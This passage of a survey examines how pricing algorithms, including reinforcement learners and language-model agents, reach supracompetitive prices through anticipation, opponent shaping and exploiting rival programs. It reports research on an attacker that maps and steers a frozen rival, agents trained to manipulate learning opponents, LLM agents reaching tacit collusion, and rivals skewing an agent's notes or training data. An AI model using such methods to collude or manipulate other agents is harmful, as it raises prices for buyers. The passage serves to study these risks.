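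The result also doesn't cover every no-regret algorithm. A 2010 result by Nadav and Piliouras implies that some pairs of these algorithms can sustain supracompetitive prices in Bertrand games. But two learners without swap regret reach competitive prices, as Hartline, Long and Zhang showed in a more general market.

These theorems isolate the effect of anticipation more cleanly than most of the experiments do. With two mean-based learners, both firms' profits end close to zero. Replacing one of them with a seller that takes the other's learning into account raises each firm's profit to about 0.37. This gain is much larger than in the linear price market, where switching to LOLA added half a percent to a firm's profit. A firm could find it just by trying a few price distributions and keeping the most profitable. The developers of such a seller might never call it opponent shaping, although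 it steers the rival's learning to its own benefit.

### One manipulator or two colluders

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the paper's theorems but disputes that they show collusion. In his view collusion requires the choices of at least two parties, and here only the optimizer behaves non-competitively. A firm uses a pricing algorithm because it doesn't know its demand, and any good algorithm must find the best price when demand is stable. When the optimizer draws its prices from a fixed distribution, the learner faces stable demand and finds its best price, as a good algorithm should. If that counted as collusion, the firm would have no way to price without colluding.

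Hartline disagrees with Arunachaleswaran and colleagues about what counts as optimising. With the best distribution, the learner charges just under 1 while the optimizer earns 0.37. Against those same prices, the optimizer could have earned nearly 1 per round by always undercutting slightly. It doesn't do so because the learner would then lower its own price, and both would earn less. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call this successful optimisation, since no other algorithm would earn more over the whole game. For Hartline, optimising over the repeated game is the very conduct that must be curbed to keep prices competitive.

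Harrington's definition does not clearly settle whether the two programs are colluding. Neither contains a scheme of rewards and punishments, so on a plain reading they are not. But the learner's ordinary adaptation deters undercutting, and adapting is in the learner's own interest. It seems clear that one firm's anticipation is enough to raise the price, and that the other firm profits without doing anything unusual. Hartline warns that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a manipulator from a seller that prices carelessly, and concludes that competitive prices require regulating both.

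### Commitment through speed and simple rules

A firm can also lead because of how often it changes its prices. Using evidence that includes hourly prices from five online retailers, Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, document that some retailers can reprice more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, firms differ in pricing frequency and choose rules that respond to rivals' prices. Simple rules can then raise prices, widen the differences between them and make mergers more harmful, even in an equilibrium that they class as competitive.

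A slow firm facing a fast one acts as a Stackelberg price leader, because it knows that its rival will respond before it can move again. It therefore charges more, and the fast firm undercuts it slightly. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, discusses why the slow firm may stay slow rather than buy faster software, even though it earns less than its rival. The linear duopoly illustrates the reason, since the leader earns less than the follower but slightly more than it would if both firms were equally fast and charged the Nash price.

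In that model the slow firm leads. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), also by Brown and MacKay, makes the fast firm the leader by letting it commit to a rule for many periods. The rule maximises the firm's long-run profit subject to making compliance worthwhile for its rival. This raises prices even if the rival cares only about its current profit, a condition that would rule out ordinary collusion.

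Harrington's table shows how this could work. Suppose seller A reprices so fast that B gains almost nothing from undercutting before A reacts. A's program charges the low price whenever B does. When B charges the high price, the program matches it 40 percent of the time and undercuts it 60 percent of the time. B earns 2 from the low price and 2.2 from the high price, so it chooses the high price. A then earns 5.2, more than the 4 it would earn if both always charged the high price. This resembles extortion, except that the rival gives in because of speed rather than patience.

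Brown and MacKay likewise find that, compared with full collusion, the fast firm can earn more and buyers can end up worse off. When they simulated a rival that sets prices with a learning rule, the market quickly converged to the coercive outcome. The result depends on a lasting difference between the firms, because a rival that acquired the same speed and could commit to its own rule would no longer be just a follower.

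In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) let both sellers react quickly and commit to a pricing rule. Each seller chooses a rule that sets its price based on the rival's current price, and keeps that rule until a randomly timed chance to revise it. Between revisions, prices settle so quickly that only the settled prices matter for profit. Each seller can also learn the other's rule easily, by trying each price once and watching the response.

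With two prices, a seller has four possible rules: always charge the low price, always charge the high price, copy the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. Suppose seller A always charges the low price and seller B has a chance to revise its rule. Whether B chooses to always charge the low price or to copy A, both earn the competitive profit for now. But if B copies, A's best choice at its next revision is to copy too and start from the high price, after which both stay there. Switching to copying doesn't reduce B's profit now and raises it later, so permanent low prices cannot be an equilibrium.

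That conclusion is stronger than the folk theorem, which does not rule out permanent low prices. Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two prices, the sellers usually end at the monopoly price, and always do under two standard forms of demand. The exception is an equilibrium in which the sellers take turns undercutting each other, which can arise only when undercutting gains a seller a lot and costs its rival little. With Harrington's profits, the rival loses too much for this, so under their theorem the high price is the only outcome, however often sellers can revise their rules. With more than two prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

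B's choice is purely anticipatory, since B adopts a rule solely for its effect on what A will choose next. But that rule is tit-for-tat, which punishes undercutting, so the outcome is much closer to collusion in Harrington's sense than the outcome between the learner and the optimizer.

The uniqueness of the outcome depends on Lamba and Zhuk's assumption that a seller looks only at its rival's current rule when it revises its own. If sellers can also consider earlier history, many more equilibria are possible, including some with sustained conflict. Lamba and Zhuk defend the assumption by arguing that those other equilibria require very specific beliefs about the rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues object that the model severely limits the algorithms available to sellers. For instance, a seller that learns from months of sales data is not following any of the four rules.

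The common difficulty for competition law is that a firm can raise prices by choosing its own software well. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion, and that antitrust law therefore cannot solve the problem.

### When the marketplace leads

A marketplace can use the same foresight to lower prices. It decides which sellers buyers see, and sellers' programs adapt to whatever it decides. Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, train a platform to choose its display rule with that adaptation in mind, extending work that Brero and colleagues presented in 2022. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of one agent making decisions on incomplete information. The method folds the sellers' learning into the platform's environment, so that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm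 can handle the rest. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The platform commits to a candidate display rule, which sets a price ceiling for every pair of prices the sellers might post.
2. Two simulated sellers learn to price under that rule. The platform receives no reward during this phase.
3. The simulator freezes the sellers' policies and lets them play. The platform's reward is the average consumer surplus at the prices they have settled into.
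4. PPO uses the reward to adjust the rule.

The platform must apply the same rule in the second and third steps. Otherwise it could teach the sellers to expect one rule and then switch to another, so their prices would not be a response to the rule in force. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, the best policy in the combined problem is also the platform's best commitment, given how the sellers learn. They also show that an update based only on the third step can push the platform in the wrong direction, because it ignores how the rule affected what the sellers learned.

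Unlike LOLA and Stackelberg gradients, the method doesn't differentiate through the sellers' updates. During training, a second network that estimates future reward takes the sellers' internal learning state as input. The display rule uses only the posted prices, so a real platform could apply it without access to the sellers' code.

The test market uses the same demand as the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, with two Q-learning sellers and 15 possible prices from 1.0 to 2.1. The sellers' unit cost is either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability, and they know which it is but the platform does not. This makes the platform's task harder, because a price ceiling that suits the low cost would force high-cost sellers to sell at a loss or be hidden from buyers.

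The researchers compared the learned rules with two simpler ones. A fixed cap shows every seller that charges 1.55 or less. A "clipped-minimum" rule shows both sellers if neither charges more than about 1.31. If either charges more than that and their prices differ, it shows only the cheaper one. It never shows a seller that charges more than 1.55. Average consumer surplus across the two costs was as follows.

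| Display rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| **Best of 10,000 random rules** | 0.464 |
| **Fixed cap** | 0.643 |
| **Learned rule, mean of 25 runs** | 0.697 |
| **Clipped minimum** | 0.736 |
| **Learned rule, median of 25 runs** | 0.743 |

The learned rules averaged 8.4 percent above the fixed cap. Twenty runs beat the cap, but five fell so far short of it that they pulled the mean below that of the clipped-minimum rule. By the same demand formula, sellers charging the Nash price without intervention would leave buyers with about 0.53. Even the best random rule left buyers with less than that, so a badly chosen display rule can hurt them more than ordinary competition with no rule.

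One of the best learned rules scored 0.755. In all 25 fresh tests at each cost, it brought the sellers to a price of 1.31 when their cost was low and 1.55 when it was high. Both are well below the Nash prices for this market, about 1.47 and 1.90, so the platform did more than prevent collusion. At the low cost, the platform would hide a seller that raised its price above 1.31, and a seller that cut its price to 1.24 would earn a profit of 0.133 instead of 0.152, so neither seller had a reason to change its price.

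The clipped-minimum rule creates the same incentives at those prices, but it steered low-cost sellers to 1.31 in only 20 of 25 tests. The two rules differ only in how they treat unequal prices, which affects the profits sellers encounter while exploring. Accounting for how sellers learn therefore produced a gain that equilibrium analysis alone would not have revealed, though the gain over a well-chosen simple rule was small.

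Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) had already studied platforms that steer buyers towards cheaper sellers. They also used Q-learning sellers, but with a single fixed cost. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the hidden costs and let the platform learn its rule. Between its two bounds, the clipped-minimum rule works much like the earlier proposal, giving prominence to whichever seller charges less. It is also easier to explain to sellers than a learned table of ceilings. But it still required some foresight, since the researchers chose its bounds by testing every possible pair against simulated learners.

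The main weakness is the assumption about sellers. The guarantee holds only for the simulator's learning procedure, and the researchers leave open whether the learned rule would keep its advantage against other algorithms. The simulated sellers also treat the display rule as fixed. If a platform kept retraining its rule on recent prices, a seller that anticipated this could set prices to influence the next rule, and the platform might become the follower.

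The platform's objective matters as much as its foresight. This platform maximises consumer surplus, whereas a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale might prefer higher prices. In another of the paper's experiments, two agents trade ammunition while playing the game *Space Invaders*. The transaction price moved in favour of whichever agent was allowed to commit first, buyer or seller.

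## Simulated markets with and without anticipation

Simulated markets provide most of the evidence on what sellers charge when they do not anticipate each other. Many learners that never predict how a rival will change still reach supracompetitive prices, but others in the same kinds of market settle near the Nash price. Far fewer simulations include a seller that models its rival, and in most of those the rival has already stopped learning.

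### What Q-learners reach on their own

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated values. In their main experiment, two sellers choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program sees the pair of prices from the previous round. Its table therefore covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. After every round, the program adjusts the entry it has just used:

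new value = old value + α × (profit + γ × best value in the new situation − old value)

In the standard setting, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries a random one. It tries a random price about 37 percent of the time after 250,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

Pairs of these programs took about 1.5 million rounds to settle. Their collusion index Δ was then between roughly 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented. It fell to about 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Prices also stayed high when the sellers differed and when demand fluctuated.

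To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until one program had settled, then forced it to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. The researchers interpreted this as punishment. Because each program's table includes its rival's last price, the program can learn what usually follows a price cut, even though it has no model of how its rival learns.

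Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, reproduced this response over 80 runs and then tried other disturbances. When they forced one program to raise its price for a round, the other lowered its own, although it would have gained customers by keeping its price unchanged. When they permanently fixed one program's price just above the Nash price, the other cut its price too little and lost most of its sales. Grondin and colleagues suspect that the programs have learned to return to a familiar price after a shock without learning how the market works.

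Human sellers also collude tacitly, so their prices in the same market serve as a second baseline. In Werner's (2025) *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, 60 simulated buyers bought from the cheapest seller at any price up to 4, and the competitive price was 1. Two-seller markets in which Q-learning programs set both prices were always more collusive than markets with people. When a program competed against a person, prices were similar to those between two people.

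With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one. Prices could rise again as more sellers used programs, and sometimes exceeded those in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced. The programs had finished learning before they competed with people. The most successful used win-stay, lose-shift, repeating an action after it succeeded and switching after it failed.

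### High prices that rest on a failure to learn

*Learning to Charge More* explains one way Q-learners can get stuck at a high price. Suppose every entry in both sellers' Q-tables starts at zero and, by chance, both sellers charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. That price earns a profit, so its value rises, while the value of undercutting stays at zero because neither seller has tried it. Once experimentation ends, both keep charging the high price forever.

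The paper proves that this happens with positive probability and gives a lower bound. The bound may be very small because it counts only the path on which every seller charges that price in every experimental round. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during experimentation decides which price becomes permanent. Other learned tables do contain punishments, including grim triggers that respond to any undercut with permanently low prices.

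Even simpler learners can end up in the same place. A bandit algorithm tracks only the average payoff from each of its own actions and knows nothing about its rival. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, analysed pairs of bandits in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the outcome depends on how much randomness the algorithms use:

- Identical deterministic algorithms, such as the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, always end up charging the high price.
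- Algorithms that experiment at first but gradually stop sometimes do.
- Algorithms in a broad class that never stop experimenting at random don't do so in the long run.

Harrington's table shows why. Two identical deterministic bandits make the same choice in every round, so each earns 4 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low one. Each therefore estimates that the high price is more profitable, and neither ever observes the profit of 6 from undercutting alone. Random experiments make their choices differ and reveal this gain. Small differences between the programs may not be enough, however. Douglas and colleagues found that high prices could persist when two UCB programs differed only in how they broke ties.

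Experiments with more prices suggest that this kind of collusion is fairly unusual. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, three of the four bandit types tested reached the Nash price, and only identical UCB programs kept prices high. Mixing UCB with another algorithm quickly brought prices down to Nash, and the UCB effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) varied the two sellers' exploration rates separately in a market similar to that of Calvano and colleagues. Moderate rates produced the most collusion, but none appeared when only one seller experimented. Theory also rules out high prices for some learners, including the mean-based no-regret algorithms discussed earlier.

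### Faster learners

At one price change an hour, a million rounds would take more than a century in a real market. Calvano and colleagues suggested that more advanced algorithms might collude sooner, and Frick tested this with soft actor-critic programs. These use neural networks to choose from a continuous range of prices, so what they learn about one price also informs their estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six years at the same rate.

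Punishments made a price cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of Frick's simulations. In the rest, the profitable price cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. A firm would have trouble noticing such a small gain amid ordinary fluctuations in sales, so high prices could last even without an effective punishment.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares ordinary tabular Q-learning with two deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN, in several kinds of price competition. The deep learners generally ended closer to the competitive Nash price, and pairing PPO with DQN tended to reduce supracompetitive pricing further. The deep learners also quickly earned more than Q-learners that had already trained when the two competed.

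These results only partly support the idea that better learners bring high prices down by competing. The type of algorithm seems to matter more than how sophisticated it is in general. This complicates any test of shaping, because a shaper could look collusive compared with PPO sellers but ordinary compared with Q-learners.

### Predicting prices and predicting reactions

A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand model takes a small step towards anticipation. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) compare such "informed" sellers with "oblivious" ones, which assume their sales depend only on their own price. Both types repeatedly estimate demand from noisy sales data, choose the price that looks best and add a small random change as an experiment. Informed sellers also predict what their rivals will charge next.

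Wu and Zeevi ran several simulations of two oblivious sellers in a market where the Nash price is about 1.56 and the collusive price about 2.08. The settings were the same each time, and the sellers experimented with smaller price changes over time. One run ended near the Nash price, another near the collusive price and a third in between. But oblivious sellers have a reason to experiment more. If one seller's prices vary much more than the others', it learns to price well while the others generally keep losing revenue. When all the sellers experiment persistently, prices converge to the Nash price, and the experimentation costs them revenue.

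Informed sellers reach the Nash price without that lasting cost. Whatever its rival does, an informed seller eventually earns the Nash revenue, while an oblivious one earns less. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both sellers are informed and prices are competitive. Predicting the rival's price removes a mistake that might otherwise have kept prices high.

By contrast, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* finds that when sellers ignore each other, repeatedly estimating demand and adjusting prices can make their prices move together, even if they experiment independently. This correlation raises prices. Whether such sellers compete therefore seems to depend on how long they keep experimenting.

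Predicting how a rival will react can have the opposite effect from predicting its prices. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), each of two firms fits a simple model of how its rival's price reacts, then maximises only its current profit. When the models allow feedback between the firms' prices, the outcomes are very different from the Nash prediction. Neither firm values future profit, so the threat of later punishment could not deter either firm from cutting its price.

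### Mapping a trained rival

The most direct experiments on exploiting a rival's reactions come from Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*. They trained a Q-learning seller against a copy of itself, discarded the copy and put the trained seller in a market with an "attacker". The attacker starts with no knowledge of its rival's pricing rule and proceeds as follows:

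1. It tries different prices and records how the rival responds to each pair of prices. When it runs out of new pairs nearby, it takes the shortest known route to one it has not visited.
2. It assembles the responses into a map that shows which pairs of prices can follow each other.
3. It searches the map for the repeating sequence of prices with the highest average profit.
4. It steers the market onto that sequence and stays there.

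One version of the attacker maximises its own profit. The other, which Rocher and colleagues call adversarial collusion, maximises the average of both sellers' profits while keeping them equal, so that the rival has less reason to replace its program. To estimate the rival's profit, the attacker assumes that both sellers have the same costs and face the same demand.

Rocher and colleagues tested three trained rivals. The first follows a design by Tesauro and Kephart, in a market where buyers always buy one unit from the cheapest seller. The second comes from Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), in which Q-learners that took turns setting prices learned to collude. Buyers in that market also choose the cheapest seller, but they buy less as the price rises. The third is the learner of Calvano and colleagues, with the smoother demand described earlier. The two attack columns in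 the table list the trained rival's profit first.

| Trained rival | Two trained copies, no attacker | Attacker maximises own profit | Attacker maximises the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tesauro and Kephart** | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000 and 0.600 | 0.300 each |
| **Klein** | 0.091 each | 0.000 and 0.243 | 0.091 each |
| **Calvano and colleagues** | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 each |

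The column with two trained copies is the control. Against the first rival, adversarial collusion raised profits from almost nothing to 0.300 each. Against the other two, it earned no more on average than the trained copies had earned without an attacker. It made the split more equal in the third market, but the sellers' total profit stayed at about 0.51.

The selfish attack, in which the attacker maximises its own profit, raised joint profits more than adversarial collusion did. In the third market, where the Nash profit is about 0.223 and the monopoly profit about 0.337, Δ was roughly 0.28 for both the trained copies and adversarial collusion, and about 0.64 for the selfish attack. In Klein's market, the selfish attack raised Δ from about 0.7 to almost 1. Adversarial collusion does worse because it accepts only sequences that divide the profit equally.

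Buyers can therefore pay more when one seller exploits the other than when the attacker shares the gains. Rocher and colleagues illustrate Klein's market with sellers of access to scientific articles, who can charge up to 25 euros. Under adversarial collusion, readers pay 6 euros. When the attacker exploits its rival, it sells at 12 euros, while the rival asks 18 and sells nothing.

The trained copies of the Calvano learner reached a much lower Δ here than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Calvano and colleagues reported. This may be because Rocher and colleagues let the sellers choose from more prices over a wider range and stopped training after at most a million rounds. The attack's advantage might be smaller against learners that had already reached near-monopoly profits.

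### The cost of the attack and the rival's response

The attacker needed at most 1,753 price changes to map any of the three rivals. At one change every five minutes, that would take about six days, whereas a million rounds of Q-learning would take more than nine years. The attacker often found the best sequence well before it finished mapping. It needed about 430 steps against the first two rivals and 1,451 against the Calvano learner. Its profit swings widely while it explores, so a seller whose prices change slowly would give up much more profit to map a rival.

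Mapping is harder with more sellers, because 25 prices give 625 combinations for two sellers and 15,625 for three. Rocher and colleagues still managed to attack two trained rivals at once. In the Calvano market, adversarial collusion earned the attacker 0.142 and its rivals 0.139 and 0.134. By the same demand formula, Δ is only about 0.14, half its value with two sellers. The selfish attacker earned 0.277, while its rivals earned 0.132 and 0.167. Klein's market stayed about as collusive with three sellers as with two, but in the first market adversarial profits fell to between 0.020 and 0.044 per seller. There was no comparable control with three trained sellers and no attacker.

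All these attacks work because the rival's program has stopped learning. The attacker predicts how a fixed rule will react to a price, whereas a LOLA agent would predict how its own behaviour changes the rule. Rocher and colleagues mention this second possibility only briefly. They suggest that if the rival were still learning, an attacker could manipulate the data it learns from until the rival always charged high prices, but they did not test this.

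The rival retrained after each attack, and the attacker then mapped the new program. Over ten rounds, profits declined overall. Against the first rival, the attacker earned high profits for three episodes before both sellers' profits fell to zero. The other two rivals kept recovering some profit by retraining, but both sellers ended up with less than at the start. Exploiting each version's reactions in turn therefore did not produce lasting collusion. An attacker that anticipated the retraining might have left the rival enough profit to avoid triggering it.

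Rocher and colleagues offer adversarial collusion as a remedy for this problem, but they also tested a less generous version. The attacker maximised its own profit while keeping the rival's within 0.04 of its earlier level. In Klein's market, the attacker earned 0.186 and the rival 0.062, a combined profit just below the monopoly level. The rival's owner might not notice much change in its own profit but could still see that the attacker was earning far more.

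### Unequal learners and a second objective

Most simulations give both sellers the same learning settings. Grondin and colleagues instead fixed one Q-learner's exploration schedule and varied the other's. The seller that kept experimenting for longer earned more, because it could keep learning after its rival had settled on a fixed rule, and then exploit that rule. It was difficult for both sellers to earn high profits when their schedules differed. Deng and colleagues also found that faster-learning Q-learners consistently earned more than slower ones.

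Grondin and colleagues then built a newcomer that can handle a different kind of program. It uses a neural network, takes the last ten rounds of prices as input, and learns from two sets of data, 4,000 observations from before it entered the market and the latest 400. If its recent profits fall below a threshold, it learns more from the recent data, so it can adjust when the incumbent's pricing rule changes without mapping every pair of prices again.

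Designers can also give the incumbent's market share some weight in the newcomer's reward, so that the reward depends on both sellers' success. A newcomer trained this way quickly reached a collusive outcome against an incumbent with a fixed policy, whereas a newcomer trained without that weight quickly learned to exploit the incumbent. It needed more steps than the attacker of Rocher and colleagues, but its method doesn't depend on a small list of prices.

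In a further test, the incumbent temporarily dropped its price to just above the Nash level. The newcomer immediately cut its own price, kept learning and adapted again when the incumbent changed back. Grondin and colleagues conclude that flexible sellers make supracompetitive prices more robust. This test is limited evidence for that, because they used the selfish objective and changed the incumbent's policy by hand. The newcomer recovers quickly after its rival changes but does not try to influence the change. The second objective also makes the collusive result less surprising, because a purely self-interested seller would put no weight on its rival's market share.

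### Choosing an algorithm before deployment

Firms can also anticipate each other when they choose their software. This choice is central to the argument in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) that algorithmic collusion requires coordination between designers. In the paper's model, each of two designers sets a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. With ten values for each setting, a designer has 1,000 options and the pair has a million combinations. The researchers simulated every combination 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and counted all profit earned, including during learning.

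Only one combination of settings was an equilibrium, meaning that neither designer could gain by changing its own settings. Both designers chose the same settings in that equilibrium, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher profits were possible, but the most collusive combinations required the designers to choose different settings, and at least one designer would have wanted to change its own. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that highly collusive algorithms must be "orchestrated", and that choosing their settings jointly is explicit collusion by the designers.

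The simulations show only that independent designers would not choose highly collusive settings for this kind of Q-learner in this market. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that changing how firms obtain their programs can change the answer. In their model, firms start with policies that have already been trained at no cost, and each firm chooses a type of policy and a rule for updating it in the market.

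Luo and colleagues classify policies by how well they cooperate with their training partner and how well they do against an opponent that plays the best reply to them. They then simulate many pairings and look for equilibria, which are choices that neither firm would want to change. In a small example using the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat scores well on both measures because its opponent's best reply is to cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with its partner but loses to an opponent that always defects. In one equilibrium, the firm with win-stay, lose-shift keeps updating while the firm with tit-for-tat leaves its policy fixed, and the two cooperate. The fixed policy gives the learning firm a steady reason to cooperate, much like the shapers in *The Good Shepherd*.

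In the pricing experiments with equal costs, every kind of algorithm tested, including Q-learning, UCB and language models, had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. But Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the pairs of trained policies, so the high prices did not depend on punishments that a rational seller would carry out. Collusion between Q-learners was weaker when they had less time to interact or started with pessimistic estimates. When the sellers' costs differed, rational choice of strategy suppressed much of the collusion that Calvano and colleagues had found with matching algorithms.

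A designer can also build a program to collude when possible and compete otherwise. Meylahn and den Boer (2022), in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly*, prove that if two sellers independently use their algorithm, prices converge to the level that maximises joint revenue, provided both sellers gain from it. If the rival instead uses one of a certain class of other strategies, the algorithm's price converges to the best response to the rival's final price. A firm therefore risks little by installing the algorithm first, though it gets the collusive price only if the rival installs it too. They also say that sharing demand information makes such collusion easier.

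Shaping would further weaken the argument that collusion requires coordinated design. Two firms could each install a shaper for its own benefit, and the shapers could then learn to cooperate without matching settings, as in the earlier prisoner's-dilemma comparisons.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues come closest to testing this with pricing programs, since their firms take the rival's learning into account when they choose learning rates. But each firm chooses its rate only once, and that choice can only delay the fall to competitive prices.

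### Has anyone tested shapers in a pricing market?

No published study appears to compare LOLA, M-FOS or a similar shaper with naive learners in a pricing market. The closest experiments, by Foerster and colleagues and in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used the prisoner's dilemma. That game resembles a market where sellers choose between two prices, but it leaves out small price cuts, changing demand and the long search for a profitable price.

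The closest market comparison uses people as the control. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* paired the profit-sharing algorithm described earlier with human sellers choosing quantities. Collusion formed after about 400 rounds, compared with about 800 in an earlier experiment where people played each other with the same market settings. In the last 200 rounds, the algorithm's median profit was 70.30, slightly above the theoretical collusive profit of 69.00 and the 68.53 that people earned in that earlier experiment. The algorithm's designers gave it a rule that rewards restraint, so the experiment can't show whether a shaper would discover such a rule.

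A direct test would compare three pairings in the same market with the same starting conditions: two naive learners, a naive learner and a shaper, and two shapers. It would need several kinds of naive learner, because Q-learning and PPO give very different baselines. Researchers could then force a price cut twice, once with learning on and once with it off, to distinguish an attempt to influence learning from a fixed punishment.

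The table compares the main market studies by what a seller anticipates. "Nothing" means the seller has no explicit model of its rival, though it may respond to past prices.

| Study | What a seller anticipates | Control or benchmark | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calvano and colleagues** | Nothing | Nash and monopoly outcomes | High, with Δ from about 0.7 to 0.9 |
| **Werner** | Nothing | People in the same market | Higher than people with two programs; mixed results with three sellers |
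| **Douglas and colleagues** | Nothing | Bandits with different amounts of randomness | Always, sometimes or never high |
| **Deng and colleagues** | Nothing | Q-learning tables | Deep learners generally closer to Nash |
| **Wu and Zeevi** | Rivals' next prices | Sellers that ignore rivals | Converge to Nash |
| **Rocher and colleagues** | Reactions of a frozen rival | Two trained copies of the rival | Selfish attack raises joint profits in all three markets; equal sharing does so in one |
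| **Grondin and colleagues** | An incumbent's behaviour, learned from past prices | Incumbent and Nash prices | Collusive when the newcomer also values its rival's market share |
| **Luo and colleagues** | The rival firm's choice of policy and update rule | Nash and monopoly outcomes | Collusive equilibria with equal costs; much less collusion with unequal costs |
| **Carissimo and colleagues** | The rival designer's settings | Jointly chosen settings | Slightly above competitive when designers choose independently |
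| **Askenazi-Golan and colleagues** | How a firm's learning rate affects its rival's learning | Fast learning by both firms | Can stay high for longer, but end competitive |
| **LOLA or M-FOS in a pricing market** | The rival's learning updates | No published comparison found | Unknown |

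## Language-model agents deployed together

Sellers have begun to let language models set prices. Keppo and colleagues cite a small shop where Anthropic let its model Claude set the prices, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI was setting some of its domestic fares. A language model can set prices from its first day by following plain-English instructions, without the million practice rounds that a Q-learner needs. Researchers have trained language models to shape opponents in simple games and have let ordinary language models compete on price, but nobody appears to have had models trained to shape opponents compete on price.

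### What a rival can change, and how quickly

A language-model agent can adapt through the price history it reads, the notes it keeps, and retraining by its developer. A rival can influence and observe different things in each case.

The price history changes fastest. In each round, the agent's prompt lists recent prices and the agent's own sales, going back 20 rounds in some experiments and 100 in others. The model's weights stay the same, so any adaptation is in-context learning. A rival adds to the prompt by setting its own prices, and it can observe the effect in the agent's next price. Weis and colleagues found that small networks trained against varied opponents can learn to steer each other in this way. The main price experiments with language models use general-purpose models without such training.

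In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each agent ends its reply with a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each, which then appear in its next prompt. An agent might note, for example, that rivals don't follow small price changes. That note is a simple model of the rivals' reaction rule, and it can persist after the prices it was based on have dropped out of the history. A rival could therefore try to influence what the agent notes, perhaps by responding to every price cut for a few weeks. The rival couldn't read the notes, so it would have to infer from later prices whether this had worked.

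In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had pairs of agents compete in simulated markets while another language model repeatedly revised the strategic advice they received. The agents reached stable tacit collusion and coordinated much better than agents without the revised advice, even in markets that were not used to revise it. But the agents shared the same advice, which independent competitors would not normally do unless they bought it from the same vendor.

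Retraining is the slowest way for a rival to influence an agent. If a developer trains a model on records of past sales, a rival's prices affect the data and therefore the model's next weights. A rival could fairly easily influence an agent that a firm fine-tunes on its own sales, but it would find a model that a vendor trains for thousands of customers much harder to influence, because each rival contributes little of the data. The rival would also see its effect only when the vendor released a new version, mixed with the effects of every other change.

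Gradient-based LOLA is poorly suited to language-model agents deployed by competing firms, because it needs the rival's parameters and payoff function, which a competitor wouldn't share. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Model-free shaping needs only a record of play and learning opponents to practise on. After training, an agent that uses in-context shaping needs only the price history. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects a firm from LOLA but not from these other methods.

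### A language model trained to shape

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) adapts model-free shaping to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, follows the design of SHAPER, which tracks its opponent in the memory of a recurrent network. Most language models have no such memory, so ShapeLLM gives the shaper a prompt containing both players' actions in the last round and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred.

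The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In each trial, a shaper and a naive learner played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode, using PPO to raise its own payoff. The shaper updated only after all five episodes, to raise its total payoff. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and had each trained pair play 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

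| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for cooperation** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

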